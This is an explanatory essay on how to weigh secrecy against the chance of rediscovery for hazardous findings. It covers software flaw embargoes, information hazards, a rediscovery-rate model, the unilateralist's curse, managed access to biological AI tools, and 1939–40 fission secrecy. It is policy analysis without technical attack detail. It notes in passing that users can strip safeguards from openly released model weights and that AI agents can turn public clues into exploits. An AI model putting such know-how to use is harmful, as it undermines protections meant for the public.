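# Controlling the disclosure of hazardous information when others may rediscover it

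## What hazardous information is and why rediscovery matters

Some true information can cause harm when it reaches the wrong people. Examples are the working principle of a weapon, a method for making a dangerous virus, and a flaw in software that millions of people run. Whoever learns such information first must choose whether to publish it, tell a few people or keep it secret. A disclosure control is any deliberate limit on who learns a finding, how much of it they learn, or when. Governments, scientists, software companies and AI developers all use such controls, and all face the problem that somebody else may find the same thing independently.

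A researcher might discover a flaw that lets an outsider seize control of millions of office computers. The flaw is a zero-day, which means the people responsible for fixing it do not know about it. If she publishes it, the computers' owners learn of the danger and the software's maker comes under pressure to write a repair, or patch, but criminals learn of the flaw too. If she says nothing, the computers stay open to attack, and anyone who finds the flaw later can use it against people who have had no warning.

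Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing a method for making a new virus also warns defenders, but the warning helps them much less if no vaccine or treatment is within reach. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example.

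Security researchers usually handle the dilemma through coordinated disclosure. They first tell those who can fix a flaw, then tell the public after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC, an organisation that helps finders and software makers deal with each other, describes the participants as repeatedly asking "Who else needs to know what, and when?" CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* says the process ends when nobody else needs to know. Until the public is told, those who know about the finding are under an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set date.

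Embargoes vary widely in length and are getting shorter. The maximum on a group of open-source security mailing lists is 14 days, according to Dahlman's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives software makers 90 days. That will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026). The AI company Anthropic has already cut its window from 90 days to 30 for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company presents the change as a response to AI systems' ability to find flaws.

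### Details, ideas and signals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for such dangers, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true "information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false rumours, however harmful, but is wide enough to include film spoilers and embarrassing facts. Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information so far outweigh its harms.

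Three of Bostrom's kinds of information hazard matter most for weapons, pathogens and software. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration alone is enough. Once one country has exploded a nuclear weapon, every other country knows that such a weapon can be built and that money spent on trying need not be wasted.

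An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas and data are already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for the ones worth pursuing, and a signal that experts fear a particular one shortens that search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give the example of al-Qaeda, which started a bioterror programme because of American concern about bioterrorism. By this reasoning even a footnote adds a little to the risk, and *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits the citations from one passage.

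Bostrom warns that secrecy can send the same signal, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues think this danger is greatest when the attempt comes after the finding has started to circulate, because a public dispute over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to that paper.

A control can therefore withhold the details of hazardous information and still reveal that it exists. Project Zero does this deliberately. Since July 2025 it has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which maker received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. The notices are meant to alert companies that build other firms' components into their own products, so that they are ready to pass on the repair. Willis (2025), who set out the policy, called the notices "an alert, not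 a blueprint for attackers". The practice continued in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's public list of notices, *Reporting Transparency*, included flaws in Apple's macOS that the team had reported on 30 October.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on makers to patch quickly but thought that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. Attackers probably learn little from the name of a large and famous product, since they were looking there already, but they might learn more from the name of an obscure component.

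### Four routes to a secret

A second party can learn a secret through publication or a leak, through theft, through independent rediscovery, or through rediscovery aided by hints. The four can look much alike from the outside, but they call for different responses, and a controller who mistakes one for another may make things worse.

In a publication or a leak, somebody who holds the secret passes it on, with or without permission. One person who disagrees with the rest is enough to disclose it, which is the central problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. CERT/CC observes that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join an embargo and as the embargo lasts longer, so the remedies are to include fewer parties and shorten the embargo.

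Outsiders can steal secrets without the help of a disloyal insider. In 2015 hackers broke into the US Office of Personnel Management and gained access to the records of 22 million government employees and family members. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* describes this breach as one of a long series of such losses. The remedy for this kind of theft is to better protect the places where secrets are stored.

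Loyal staff and strong locks can't prevent independent rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same thing by its own work. As CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* puts it, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." But the first party can use its head start, the time between a first discovery and the moment others have it. During this time, defenders can write patches, develop vaccines or replace weak equipment. If they do none of this, secrecy only postpones the harm. The expected length of the head start depends on the rediscovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that someone else finds a given secret. A little probability theory turns an estimate of this rate into an estimate of the head start.

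Hinted rediscovery lies in between. The second party does its own work and never receives the finding, but it knows that the finding exists or where to look. A very small hint can be enough. In CERT/CC's example, a researcher mentions in passing that she has found some interesting things in a certain product, and somebody else starts searching the same product. Guarding the details does not prevent this, so a controller who wants to prevent it has to consider what others could infer from its announcements, silences and sudden changes of behaviour.

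The distinction matters in practice when a software maker, halfway through an embargo, receives a second report of the same flaw. If the second finder worked independently, the flaw is probably easy to find, and others may have found it and told no one, which is an argument for publishing early. If the second finder was following a tip, the report is much weaker evidence that strangers could find the flaw, and publishing early would expose users before a patch exists. CERT/CC advises makers to check whether the two reports really are independent, and to decide case by case. Independence is hard to check because finders talk to each other and look for flaws in the same places. Some companies also pay rewards for reports, and CERT/CC has seen finders share a discovery before reporting it so that several of them can claim the money.

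A controller may also make the opposite error and mistake an independent discovery for a leak. It then searches for a leaker who does not exist, and perhaps cuts off the people who were preparing the defence.

It also matters who is likely to rediscover the information. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the finding but could not have made it themselves. Lewis and colleagues reach a similar rule for biology. Scientists can share an easily found hazard widely if the likely adversaries are few and highly sophisticated, because those adversaries probably have it or soon will. Publicising the same hazard is risky if the likely adversaries are many and unskilled, because a step that any expert could take may still stop most of them. The argument that someone will find the information anyway is therefore good when the concern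 is a rival state's laboratory, but poor when it is a lone amateur.

In a variant of that argument, researchers say that withholding a result achieves nothing because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this and want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their objection seems right, since every group can make the same argument about the others, and then all of them publish. But it doesn't apply to the claim that an attacker will make the discovery independently, because the attacker doesn't care what norms the field adopts.

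### What an open network changes

The internet makes disclosure easier. A leaker once needed a newspaper, which a government could sue or persuade to wait. Just Security argues that such gatekeepers have lost most of their power now that anyone can post thousands of files. The internet also spreads finished tools as easily as facts. Schneier calls this "technique propagation", which *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) illustrates with telephones. A few specialists who know how to cheat a coin-operated phone booth are a small nuisance, but a program that lets every mobile phone owner call for free, without knowing anything about telephones, is a serious problem.

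Someone who keeps information secret can still publish it later, but disclosure is hard to reverse because information is easy to copy. Easy copying also helps defenders, who could not otherwise get a patch to millions of machines in a few days.

People who guard a secret can search for it on the open internet, and CERT/CC warns participants in an embargo that they may come across confidential material in public places. Outsiders can also uncover secrets from public information. Intelligence agencies have long combined harmless details to reveal something hidden, an approach they call the mosaic theory. Just Security describes the public doing the same to the agencies, with amateur astronomers around the world pooling their sightings to track spy satellites. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* reports that analysts using only open sources have uncovered "some of the same secrets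 as a multibillion-dollar intelligence enterprise".

AI makes this work easier. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes embargoes less effective and fast patching more urgent. Open-source projects are especially exposed because anyone can read their code and watch it change. If Madhavapeddy is right, then as searching gets easier, a hint that once only signaled that a flaw existed could be enough to build an attack.

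Controllers most need to know whether someone else has rediscovered the secret, but they can seldom tell, because a party that rediscovers it and keeps quiet leaves no trace until it acts. CERT/CC treats evidence that attackers are already using a flaw as a strong reason to publish sooner, but by then the controllers have lost their head start.

To work, a restriction has to cover every copy of the information. Deleting a file from one website does not remove the copies that readers have saved, and anyone with a saved copy can share it again. Carter and Butchello (2026) make this point about AI models that biologists use in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Once a developer has openly released a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), some version will probably always be available, and users can remove any safeguards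 the developer built in.

They recommend managed access, which means giving sensitive material only to vetted applicants, often in tiers by risk. Tools with very little potential for misuse stay open to everyone, and the checks on applicants grow stricter as that potential rises. A developer can also keep a model on its own computers and let users send it requests over the network. Users then get answers without a copy of the model, and the developer can monitor their requests and block them. Google DeepMind combines the two approaches for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone may use a version online, while people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation may download the weights.

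Managed access controls who can get copies of a model, but its protection also depends on how well it covers what is needed to rebuild the model. Carter and Butchello note that a competent user with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model without the original weights. Withholding the weights may be enough when most people can't afford the computing power, but that protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, even if the weights never leak.

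## How to weigh secrecy against the chance of rediscovery

Keeping a finding secret helps only if defenders finish their work before somebody else finds the same thing. A controller therefore has to compare how long the defence will take with how long the secret is likely to last. Engineers can often estimate the defence time, but the secret's lifetime depends on chance. The simplest way to estimate that lifetime is to assume a constant rediscovery rate, λ (lambda).

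### From a rate to a head start

If we split the waiting time T into many short periods of equal length, the chance that somebody finds the secret in a given period is λ times the period's length, and the chance that nobody does is one minus that. Multiplying the chances that nobody finds it in each period gives the chance that the secret stays undiscovered for the whole wait. As the periods get shorter, this product approaches exp(−λT), so the chance that at least one other party finds the secret within time T is 1 − exp(−λT).

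One estimate, made before AI tools could find zero-days, puts the chance that one is rediscovered at 5.7% a year. A zero-day therefore has a 94.3% chance of going a year without rediscovery, which makes λ about 0.059 per year. The formula gives a 1.4% chance that somebody else finds the flaw within 90 days and a 25% chance within five years. The five-year figure is a little less than five times 5.7% because some later finders only repeat what an earlier one found. Half of such secrets would last at least 12 years or so.

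Now suppose that others find a third of the remaining secret flaws every 90 days. (In some recent reports on AI tools, more than one party found a third of the flaws.) A year contains just over four such periods, so others find 81% of the flaws within a year and only 19% stay secret. They find half within about five months.

At the faster rate, a software maker who can patch in 30 days has an 87% chance of doing so before someone else finds the flaw. An organisation that needs five years to replace its equipment has almost no chance of finishing in time, though it would have a three-in-four chance if the rediscovery rate were 5.7% a year. A high rediscovery rate therefore favours a short embargo if the defence is quick to put in place, and a different plan if it is slow.

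In practice, the rate of rediscovery is seldom constant. New tools and background knowledge can raise it, and a hint can raise it suddenly. If λ started at the zero-day level and doubled every year, the chance of rediscovery within five years would be 84% instead of 25%. The rate can also fall as researchers move on to other problems.

The formula also goes wrong when it applies an average rate of rediscovery to a mixed collection of secrets. Suppose there are 100 secrets, of which 10 are easy, with a 50% chance of rediscovery each year, and 90 are hard, with a 0.8% chance. Others will find about 5.7 of them in the first year, the same number as if every secret had the average rate. But because most of the easy ones are found early, others will have found only about 13 after five years, compared with the 25 that the average rate would imply. A secret that has survived for a year is also more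 likely to be one of the hard ones, so its chance of rediscovery in the next year falls to about 3.4%. A controller can rely on this lower figure only if it would have noticed a rediscovery, and it seldom would.

### Why similar searchers collide

When several parties search independently, their rediscovery rates sum. Three groups with rates of 2%, 3% and 5% a year have a combined rate of 10%. A controller who fears only some of the searchers should add only those searchers' rates.

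People who search in similar ways find the same flaws far more often than chance would suggest. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally hidden flaws and two people each find 50 of them. Each flaw one person finds has a 5% chance of being found by the other, so they share 2.5 flaws on average. Now suppose that 100 of the flaws are easy to find, and that each person, with the same effort and no help from the other, finds 25 of those and 25 of the other 900. On average, they share 25 × 25 ÷ 100, or 6.25, of the easy flaws and about 0.7 of the hard ones, for a total of about 6.9.

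The chance of rediscovery varies widely around the average. An easy flaw on one list has a 25% chance of being on the other, and a hard one less than 3%. If ten more people search in the same way, at least one of them will find a given easy flaw 94% of the time, but a given hard flaw only about 25% of the time. Searchers with the same training, software tools or idea of what is worth attacking will tend to find the same flaws easy. Someone who found a flaw by using a common tool in an obvious place should therefore expect others to find it too, even if the average rate for the field is low.

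The overlap can also mislead people about how many flaws remain. Given that the two lists share 6.9 flaws, someone who assumed all flaws were equally hard to find would estimate that the program had about 360 flaws instead of 1,000. Fixing the shared flaws would leave most of the hard-to-find ones in place.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Secrecy is most useful when an adversary does not have the finding, would use it, and is unlikely to get it before the defence is ready. The chance that the adversary still does not know the finding after T years is the chance that it did not know at the start, multiplied by exp(−λT), where λ is the annual rate of rediscovery. If there is a 20% chance that a rival already knows, the chance that it does not know after five years of secrecy is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, at the rediscovery rate for zero-day vulnerabilities.

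In the other 40% of cases, secrecy keeps the finding from defenders while the rival has it. Even when the rival does not have it, secrecy does immediate harm, because people who might have built a defence do not know they need one, and scientists cannot correct the work, extend it or use it for something harmless.

US officials have to weigh secrecy against the chance of rediscovery whenever they consider classifying technical information. The classification specialist Arvin Quist addressed this in *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, written soon after the Soviet Union broke up. He advised officials to ask whether the government has the power to control the information, whether adversaries already have it, and whether adversaries could obtain it without spying, through about a person-year or less of their own work. If adversaries could do so, classification may slow US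 technology more than it slows theirs.

Officials have sometimes tried to keep secret what others could plainly see. Quist describes a nuclear weapon whose outer shape was secret, yet crews who had attached it to an aircraft behind a screen then removed the screen and let the aircraft taxi away in full view. It is harder to judge what a rival has learned in private. Experts hear about unpublished civilian research from colleagues, but a rival government that sees a result's military value will probably classify it too, so the official has to ask the intelligence agencies. Even when a rival has probably worked something out, Quist sees some value in refusing to confirm it, because the rival may remain unsure that its answer is right.

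The person-year threshold measures effort, not time. Ten people can do a person-year of work in about five weeks, and better tools can reduce the amount of work needed. A decision to classify information may therefore stop making sense even if nothing leaks.

Quist's test is mostly about adversaries. Shevlane and Dafoe give equal attention to defenders and ask what knowledge each side would have had without the publication, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers, and one capable discoverer can supply many others. Defenders might also know it already, in which case a published warning would help them little. The case for publication is strongest when attackers would probably have found the knowledge anyway and defenders would not.

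Attackers who have a piece of information may still be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would read and understand the publication, and how much money, equipment and further skill they would need. The form of the publication also affects who can use it. In AI research, a new insight helps experts who were already close to finding it, finished code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own. A researcher can release some of these and withhold others.

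How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether a remedy exists and how hard it is to spread. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Most software flaws can be patched quickly, but the only complete remedy for this one was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand, building by building. Some knowledge hardly helps defenders at all. For example, the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium is useful to a country that wants a bomb but does little to help others protect themselves against one.

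Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI research often resembles the lock more than the software flaw. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and no patch can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

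Their method lists the factors a controller should look for but doesn't explain how to combine them, and it deliberately excludes research benefits unrelated to security. A finding that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might still be worth publishing if it also cures a disease.

### How often scientists find the same thing

A controller needs evidence from past discoveries to estimate λ. The best-known early collection is *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, in which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They concluded that inventions become inevitable, but only once the conditions for them are in place.

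The sociologist Robert Merton went further, claiming in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that appear to have only one discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). As evidence, he pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that others later rediscovered, and to scientists' anxiety about being first. As Brooke explains the argument, when a discovery has a single author, other people would often have made it if that person had not made it first.

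Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Nobody could therefore use a list of successes to say how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Anyone controlling disclosure would want that number to judge how soon others might rediscover the information.

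Later researchers have tried to count all the discoveries in a field, including those that nobody duplicated. Clancy reviews several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current project. Clancy puts the chance of rediscovery at roughly 2–3% per project. The rate for US patents is much lower. Even if every official dispute between 1998 and 2014 over who invented something first was a case of independent invention, such cases made up only about 0.02% of patents.

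If the chance of rediscovery is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else makes a given discovery within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Isolated groups of scientists provide some evidence that such long gaps occur. Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart during the Cold War, and Clancy recounts how the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

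Important discoveries tend to be rediscovered sooner because more people look for them. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, the chance that no one else makes the discovery within 20 years falls to 12%. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one effort could plausibly have worked, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) finds a similar unevenness in more than 40 million journal articles, with a long tail of discoveries that had many independent finders. Merton's model implied that such discoveries should be very rare.

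All these counts depend on what reached the public record and on what the person counting regards as the same discovery. A list of double discoveries leaves out the single ones, which makes rediscovery look more common than it is. The public record also leaves out people who found something and kept quiet, or who gave up after somebody else published, which makes rediscovery look rarer than it is. For hazardous information, most finders could be missing from the record.

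The best answer to both problems comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They must deposit each structure in a shared database before publication, and the database hides it from competitors until then, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases where two or more teams had deposited the same molecule before a competitor's version became visible. They found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. About 15% of the beaten projects were never published, so searching journals alone would have missed them.

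The teams in these races almost certainly worked independently, and they studied the same molecules, so the figure is more trustworthy than any list of famous inventions. But it excludes teams that dropped out before they had a structure to deposit, and it covers only the last few months of each project. Each protein also has one correct structure, whereas two engineers can solve the same problem with different machines.

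Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to guess the chance of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it. Their average guess was 27%, and the true figure was about 3%. Scientists who overestimate the risk of being beaten may hurry. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in the most competitive races uploaded their findings two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins, and did noticeably worse work. A researcher's feeling that somebody else is about to find a hazard is therefore weak evidence and a poor reason to publish before the defence is ready.

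It is harder to tell whether a list merges different findings. Ogburn and Thomas wrote that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently, but they may not have built the same thing. Potter counts a transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926 as an earlier version of the one from Bell Labs, although almost certainly no one could have built a working one with the materials of the time. If Potter counts only successes and near-successes, the share of inventions with several inventors drops from 55% to 38%, which is still high.

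Whether two discoveries count as the same depends on the hazard. Two bomb designs that differ in every detail give their owners much the same power, so someone controlling the disclosure of bomb designs should count them as one discovery. Two flaws in the same program may give an intruder the same access, but a patch for one leaves the other open. A software maker should therefore count the flaws separately when it writes patches, and together when it estimates how soon an intruder could get in.

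Overall, the evidence supports a low rate of rediscovery for ordinary findings and a much higher one for findings whose value is obvious in advance. Many hazards are in the second group, because people already want a working weapon or a way into every office computer. Clancy suggests that a discovery is most likely to go unmade for a long time when nobody can see its importance beforehand. Others may not find a hazard of that kind for decades, unless a public warning draws attention to it.

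### When any one finder can publish

Each party that rediscovers a finding can also publish it. Suppose publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and each of the five parties that hold it has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 41%, and with 20 parties it rises to about 88%.

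When any one of several parties can act alone, the act happens more often than their shared judgment would support. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can occur even when nobody is selfish or reckless, because each party's estimate of the value of publishing contains some error, and the party with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the information is published. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is likely to be the one who has most overestimated what the goods are worth.

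A more detailed version lets the harm vary. Each party estimates the value of the act with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. If the true value is −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error, a single party will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Very harmful acts are less likely to be taken by mistake, because few people misjudge them badly enough, so the curse is worst when the decision is close.

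The parties can share their reasons and try to agree, but explaining the reasons may spread the hazardous information, and well-informed people can still disagree. If discussion is too risky or fails, they can vote. When five parties follow the majority, the finding gets out only if at least three of them are wrong at once, and the chance of that is just under 1%. This improvement depends on the parties making mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same bad estimate of the danger, voting won't correct it.

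Independent finders often do not know who the others are, so they can't vote. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each could imagine the vote and act only if a majority would probably approve. Each can also discount its own judgment by asking what it would believe if it were the most optimistic of the group. In their model, two parties should each act only when the estimated benefit is above 0.54 standard deviations, and four only when it is above one. A finder has to guess the number of parties, and can base the guess on estimates of the rediscovery rate. The more others it expects to have made the same discovery, the more reason it has to hesitate.

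Parties can also defer to an institution, or create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, where they agreed on guidelines. National laws can also restrain parties within a country, but the same problem may then arise between countries, because the most optimistic government can still go ahead.

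Deference can also silence people who are right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the hopeless US position in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so he would have lost a vote among them. They reply that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects, and that dissenters who did good may be remembered more often than those who did harm. They also concede that the unilateralist's curse may have been beneficial overall in periods when people were too obedient.

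A reply on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people are still too obedient. Loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already discourage dissent too strongly, it says, and a general rule of conformity would add to that pressure. The post recommends arguing instead from the specific harm a disclosure could do. It accepts that caution is right for weapons technology, but says that the harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals who act alone are a minor factor.

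The curse also applies in reverse when any one party can block an act. If five parties must all approve a warning that the public needs, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the warning fails 41% of the time. An embargo that lets every member veto publication therefore replaces a bias toward disclosure with a bias toward secrecy, while a majority vote guards against both.

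Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, judges whether the problem deserves special attention by whether later checks would catch a bad decision. Many fields have such checks. For example, a chemist who wrongly promotes a promising drug does little harm, because years of safety trials follow. Deference matters more where such checks are missing, as with rare catastrophes, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Publishing a pathogen method fits this description well.

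A person who fears that the group is suppressing a warning may not have to choose between silence and full publication, because coordinated disclosure is often possible. But this helps little when the people who could fix the problem want it kept secret, as in Ellsberg's case.

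## Nuclear weapons secrets, 1939 to 1979

In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a finding secret before anybody knew how dangerous it was. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up sets off others. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

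In December 1938 chemists in Germany split uranium. A chain reaction now looked possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split more. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction was unlikely.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. He had sent no cable by March, when the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's and Szilard's groups had independently found the same thing and put the number at about two per fission, barely enough for a chain reaction. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, after a long argument, Fermi agreed to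 ask the journal to hold them.

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on the exact number of neutrons released per fission, which was still unpublished. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined too.

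### One refusal

In his first reply, Joliot called the plan "very reasonable" but too late. He had learned of an American press release about the Washington group's work and believed the important facts were already public. Szilard cabled back that the Washington group had seen a different, harmless effect. Joliot answered the same day that he would publish.

Joliot's other reasons were that he believed in the international fellowship of scientists and that his team needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which it thought much closer than a bomb. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group seemed to be promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Fermi had written to Joliot in February, but he said nothing about secrecy and mentioned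 that he was working on fission himself, which gave the French a reason to hurry.

Joliot's refusal ended the agreement for everybody. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, but the refusal also reduced what the others stood to gain from silence. If the French published, the Americans would lose credit by staying silent and protect very little. Szilard disagreed, arguing that if the others kept their results secret, they would see Joliot's while he could not see theirs, and he would have to join them. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia whom Fermi and Szilard had asked to decide, thought secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers were published.

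On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three others wrote to German ministries. *New report* (2015), a summary of Szilard's efforts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), even says that the publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes.

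Weart writes that the plan came "within an inch of success". Even if Joliot had joined, the secret probably would not have lasted long. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out that a reactor was possible, given a suitable material to slow the neutrons down. The published French figures had given them a partial hint, so we cannot tell how quickly they would have worked this out without the figures. But all four countries had physicists able to do the work.

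### What the silence of 1940 achieved

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. A US government committee on uranium left the matter to the physicists, and at one of its meetings in April 1940 an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper on reactors. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold his own, which predicted that a reactor would produce a new element that could fuel a bomb. In June, however, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not seen its connection with fission, so they had no reason to keep it secret.

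The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. He chaired a new subcommittee of the National Research Council and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors would send him papers on fission before publication, and his committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Authors would eventually see their work in print with its original date and a note acknowledging their public spirit, which addressed the fear of losing credit that had troubled the French. Breit also needed the consent of only a few editors, rather than every laboratory, and he asked for it while the German army was defeating France. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

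Withholding one measurement may have affected the war. In early 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, as graphite, absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a practical material for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but Pegram now took Szilard's side, and it went unpublished. Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was rare, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that the Germans might have taken a different course if the American figure had been published.

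Historians disagree about how much this silence mattered. Mark Walker, who has studied the German project in detail, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the bad result to impurities in the graphite. On Walker's account, the army's weapons office knew this and still preferred heavy water, because making graphite pure enough would have cost too much. If so, the officials would have learned little from the American figure. According to MIRI's summary, secrecy probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, since the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, mainly blame poor priorities and organisation. The silence probably reinforced a German mistake, but it is a weak explanation for the failure of the whole project. It also hindered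 allies, because British researchers followed French refugees in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

The lack of published research itself suggested that secret work was under way. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice because so little new research was free of secrecy. In the Soviet Union, Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any bombardment, noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Outsiders again drew conclusions from official silence in 2026, over weaknesses in encryption.

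The effect of Flerov's famous inference is uncertain. A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books notes that the letter might not have made a difference by itself. Flerov had shown that a scientist could detect the programme from a library, but Stalin had better evidence from spies, who had obtained a British report which said that an atomic bomb was feasible. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the first such intelligence to autumn 1941, months before Flerov wrote. The order to resume research came in September 1942.

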